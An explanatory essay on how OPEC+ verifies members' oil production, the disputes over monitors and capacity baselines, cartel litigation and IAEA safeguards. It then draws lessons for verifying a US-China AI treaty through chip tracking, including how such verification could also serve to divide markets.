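OPEC can't rely on its members' own production figures. Mollet and Al Muhanna, two researchers at a Saudi institute, explain why in *OPEC Oil Production Data* (2018). A country gains from exaggerating its output when it wants a bigger quota, and from understating it when it has exceeded its quota. Iraq's oil ministry reported almost exactly 4.36 million barrels a day every month from September 2017, which the researchers consider a strong sign of manipulation.

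OPEC therefore asks several outside organisations, which it calls secondary sources, to estimate each country's production. It averages their estimates to judge whether members have kept to their quotas, according to S&P Global.

Nearly all of this oil leaves by tanker, so the monitors start with exports, then add what the country used at home and what it put into storage. A country that ships 3 million barrels a day, refines 0.6 million, burns 0.3 million in power stations and stores 0.1 million must have produced 4 million. Exports are the easiest part to estimate, although crews can switch off a tanker's tracking signal, and the signal doesn't show how much oil is on board. Domestic use is harder to estimate. Saudi power stations burned between 300,000 and 650,000 barrels a day depending on the season, and the official figures came out two months late. The monitors fill such gaps by talking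 to people in ports, ministries and oil companies.

In 2016 the monitors' estimates of OPEC's total output in a single month differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day. Averaging the estimates helps if the errors are independent, but Mollet and Al Muhanna found that many of the monitors consult each other before publishing and work in "something of an echo chamber".

OPEC+ countries also choose who monitors their production. In March 2022 they dropped the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents oil-consuming countries and had been pressing for more supply. The IEA responded by making its monthly estimates of OPEC+ production public. In February 2025 ministers replaced the consultancy Rystad and the US government's energy statistics agency with three private firms, according to the BOE Report.

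Members can also try to change what the monitors measure. In July 2025 Saudi Arabia asked them to report how much oil it had supplied to the market in June instead of how much it had pumped, according to Energy Connects' *Saudis Ask OPEC Watchers for Data Change to Meet Quota* (2025). The IEA put Saudi production at 9.8 million barrels a day, well over the quota of about 9.37 million. Much of the extra oil had gone into storage, so the kingdom's figure for marketed supply was 9.352 million, just under the quota.

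### Repayment, punishment and compliance

A committee of ministers reviews production every two months. Members that exceed their targets submit schedules for producing less later to compensate. For example, a country with a target of 1.5 million barrels a day that pumps 1.7 million for three months could compensate by pumping 1.4 million for the next six.

Saudi Arabia can also punish cheating by raising its own output, which lowers the price for everyone. A study by Dibooglu and a co-author found that it does this when many members cheat. In 2025 delegates said that the kingdom had pushed OPEC+ to restore production quickly in part because it was impatient with Kazakhstan and other overproducers. The outside firms therefore perform only one of a cartel's three tasks, the monitoring. The ministers agree on the targets, and the threat of punishment comes mainly from Saudi Arabia.

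The political scientist Jeff Colgan told Good Authority that OPEC's members exceeded their quotas in 96 percent of months between 1982 and 2009. He concludes that OPEC may be a cartel in the legal sense but not in the economic sense, because its attempts to collude are so ineffective.

Six of the eight core OPEC+ members exceeded their targets by a combined average of 252,000 barrels a day from January 2024 to July 2025, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025). That was less than 1 percent of the eight members' total output. In November 2025 the eight together produced 90,000 barrels a day less than their target, which Argus Media attributed largely to cuts compensating for earlier overproduction and to some members' difficulty in producing more. These figures are in barrels, unlike Colgan's, which is in months, so they do not show how much compliance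 has improved.

Members have been slow to make up for exceeding their quotas. By July 2025 the six countries' monthly excesses added up to 4.779 million barrels a day. In April 2026 four countries still planned to make up 3.797 million, counted the same way, between March and June, and Kazakhstan had the most to make up, according to TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 3.797 mbd of excess oil production*. On November 1 seven members repeated their commitment to "full conformity", as Lee (2026) reports in *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels*. But compliance in 2026 is hard to interpret because the US war against Iran has largely closed the Strait of Hormuz since February, and a Gulf country that cannot ship its oil may stay under its quota whether or not it intends to.

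### The dispute over capacity

On November 30, 2025, OPEC+ ministers agreed to have outside firms assess how much each country could produce. The assessments would become the baselines for quotas from 2027. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) gives the definition of capacity as the most crude oil a country could bring into production within 90 days and sustain for a year, allowing for maintenance. A US firm would assess most members, and a firm from elsewhere would assess Russia and Venezuela, which were under sanctions. Iran's capacity would be its average production from August to October 2026, as estimated by the secondary sources.

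A higher capacity figure is valuable because it raises a country's quota. If every member had to cut 10 percent from its baseline, an extra 500,000 barrels a day of assessed capacity would add 450,000 barrels a day to a country's quota, worth $31.5 million a day at $70 a barrel. The assessors also consider planned drilling and new projects, so they learn more about a country's intentions than a firm that tracks tankers does. MEES (2025), an oil industry journal, expected the change to make OPEC+ more effective at managing the market.

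It has not done so yet. The American firm, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, completed its work, and OPEC's secretary-general praised the process as "independent and objective", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026). But Iraq rejected the firm's preliminary assessment of 4.9 million barrels a day as too low, and Kazakhstan also objected. On November 29, 2026, the ministers postponed using the results (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, 2026). Members can hold more talks with the consultants until the end of March, and the next decision is due in June 2027. Delegates said the existing targets would continue for the first quarter.

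A member state that dislikes a finding can also leave. Angola left in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it wanted, and the United Arab Emirates left OPEC+ in May 2026. Iraq had warned that it might follow. On December 1 its oil ministry denied any plan to leave but asked for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026).

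### Why buyers get little help from the courts

If private oil companies set quotas this way, American courts would probably condemn the quotas under the per se rule. In December 1978 a union, the International Association of Machinists, sued OPEC and its 13 member countries under section 1. The union's members bought petrol and worked in industries that used petroleum. The trial court ruled for the OPEC countries, partly because it considered them immune as sovereign states.

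The Ninth Circuit upheld the result for a different reason in *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries* (1981). Judge Choy's opinion applied the act of state doctrine, under which American courts avoid politically sensitive disputes that would require them to judge a foreign government's sovereign acts. By granting an injunction, the court would have been telling foreign governments how to use their own natural resources, and it might have interfered with American diplomacy. Choy also found "no international consensus condemning cartels, royalties, and production agreements". The court did not decide whether the quotas were lawful.

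A court might decide the case differently today. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, the Supreme Court later narrowed the act of state doctrine, in 1990, and the immunity of foreign states for commercial activity, in 1992. Antonin Scalia, who had represented the OPEC countries in the union's appeal before becoming a judge, wrote both opinions. Even so, every attempt to sue OPEC had failed by the time of the blog's 2022 post.

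U.S. senators have repeatedly proposed a bill called NOPEC, which would remove the sovereign immunity that protects OPEC+ countries and their national oil companies from price-fixing claims. The latest attempt identified here is reported in EnergyNow's *U.S. senators reintroduce bill to pressure OPEC oil producer group* (2023). Ten people cited in *Exclusive-US pushed Venezuela, Iraq to consider leaving OPEC, sources say* (Ghaddar, Rasheed and Parraga, 2026) said that in 2026 the American government pressed Venezuela and Iraq to consider leaving OPEC and stopped Venezuela from paying its membership dues. Iraq's oil ministry denied that Washington had pressured it.

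### Nuclear inspectors and the unequal treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects rival states and learns information they would not share with each other. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and use seals and cameras to help detect any removal between visits.

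The agency bases its checks on how much material a bomb needs and how quickly someone could make one. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to protect commercial secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors see all the centrifuges at its Resende uranium plant, and the two sides settled on checks that left much of the equipment hidden. The agency tells governments whether it has accounted for a country's nuclear material, but does not give them the designs of the country's plants. If it finds a violation, its board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council.

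The IAEA therefore resembles OPEC's monitors in checking claims that rivals would not accept from one another. But drivers and factories may pay more when an oil producer keeps to its quota, whereas the IAEA helps prevent the building of nuclear weapons, which makes neighbouring countries safer without raising prices for consumers.

Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also protects the states that have them. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. They must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons. India, which never joined, calls the treaty discriminatory. The complaint is also commercial, because exporting countries restrict sales of enrichment technology, which can leave other countries dependent on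 a few suppliers of nuclear fuel.

Defenders reply that a country without nuclear weapons benefits when its neighbours don't have them either. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, went further in 1991 by creating a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, although most of the cuts came from decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow.

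The reply gives a good reason for a country without weapons to join, but it does not answer the complaint about inequality, because a rule can make everyone safer and still preserve the advantage of countries that already had weapons when it took effect.

### What an AI verifier would see and report

Proposals for verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China mostly treat advanced chips as the equivalent of nuclear material, partly because few companies can make them. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the data centre's owner would keep records that let inspectors confirm how the model had reached that state. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

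Other proposals would check how each side uses its computing power, much as the compute audits proposed for rival labs would. A common verifier would know where each country kept its advanced chips, how many it had, and something about how it used them. It might also see training records that reveal valuable methods. To verify a limit on training, it could report only whether it had accounted for the declared chips and whether it had found any run above the limit. Both governments would need to hear about a suspected breach quickly, but they wouldn't need a copy of each other's models or a list of each other's customers.

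An AI treaty could follow the IAEA's approach to setting an inspection schedule. Suppose a forbidden model takes 300,000 chip-months to train. If inspectors check the declared chips every three months, a country would have to divert at least 100,000 of them to finish between visits. If they check every month, it would have to divert 300,000, which would be much harder to hide. But if better methods halved the computing power needed, 150,000 chips would be enough to finish between monthly visits. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall that way, so an AI treaty would need updating more often than nuclear safeguards do. Chips that inspectors had never found would be a separate danger.

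The IAEA's existence is evidence that rival states will admit inspectors to sensitive sites, but not that they could verify AI training. The second claim is an inference from the technical proposals, and two governments trying to deceive each other would test those proposals much harder than their designers can.

OPEC's experience also gives reason to doubt a treaty meant purely for safety. Its members replaced monitors, argued over definitions and delayed a finding they disliked. An AI treaty could face the same problems. If a country classified a new training run as routine maintenance of an old model, the verifier could measure its chips accurately and still miss the breach.

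### The same inspections with a different aim

The two governments could also use such a verifier to protect their own industries. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading AI models, so an agreement between the two countries could leave everyone else with few alternatives. The table shows how the same checks could support either kind of agreement.

| What the verifier checks | Limit on dangerous systems | Division of the market |
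|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Neither country has a hidden data centre big enough for a forbidden training run | Neither country expands its computing capacity beyond a quota |
| Training records | Neither country trains a model above the danger threshold | Neither country improves its products faster than agreed |
| Chip exports | Chips go only where inspectors can track them | Each country sells only to the buyers assigned to it |
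| Access to advanced models | Companies screen users who might build weapons | Each country's companies stay out of the other's territory |

Suppose American and Chinese companies compete for 10 million users in a third country, who each pay $20 a month. The two governments then agree that only American companies will serve that country and only Chinese companies will serve another of the same size. If the price rises to $30 and nobody cancels, the first country's users pay an extra $100 million a month. The verifier could still accurately report that both governments had fully complied with the agreement.

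The information a treaty requires can help outsiders tell whether it is meant to prevent dangerous training or to keep computing power scarce. A verifier does not need to know which countries a company's customers live in or what they pay to check a limit on training. If the treaty requires that information, the states that drafted it should have to explain why. This test cannot identify every harmful agreement, because the verifier needs much the same data to check a cap on chips for either purpose.

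Restrictions on access are harder still to judge, because keeping a model that can design weapons away from most of the world could make everyone safer and also preserve two countries' advantage, as the nuclear treaty preserves that of five. Excluded countries would have a stronger complaint about AI, because the same model might help their hospitals and businesses. The AI treaty would be easier to defend if any country that accepted inspections could buy chips and use models on the same terms as the two founders, and if the excluded countries had a say in setting the danger threshold.

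OPEC shows that rival states will use outsiders to monitor a commercial restriction, and the risk of an AI cartel is an inference from that example. An AI cartel is more plausible in some ways, because two governments can agree more easily than 21 can, and a treaty could bind companies that would otherwise face antitrust claims. But oil exporters mainly want revenue, while the United States and China also want military and political influence over each other. Each might prefer winning a third country as an ally to leaving it to the other for the sake of higher prices. OPEC's long record of overproduction also suggests that even a well-monitored division of the market might not last.

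A country that lost access would probably get little help from American competition law. A court might see an agreement between governments on AI security as even more politically sensitive than oil quotas, although the Supreme Court's later rulings leave some room for a challenge. The NOPEC bill would not help either, because it covers only petroleum.
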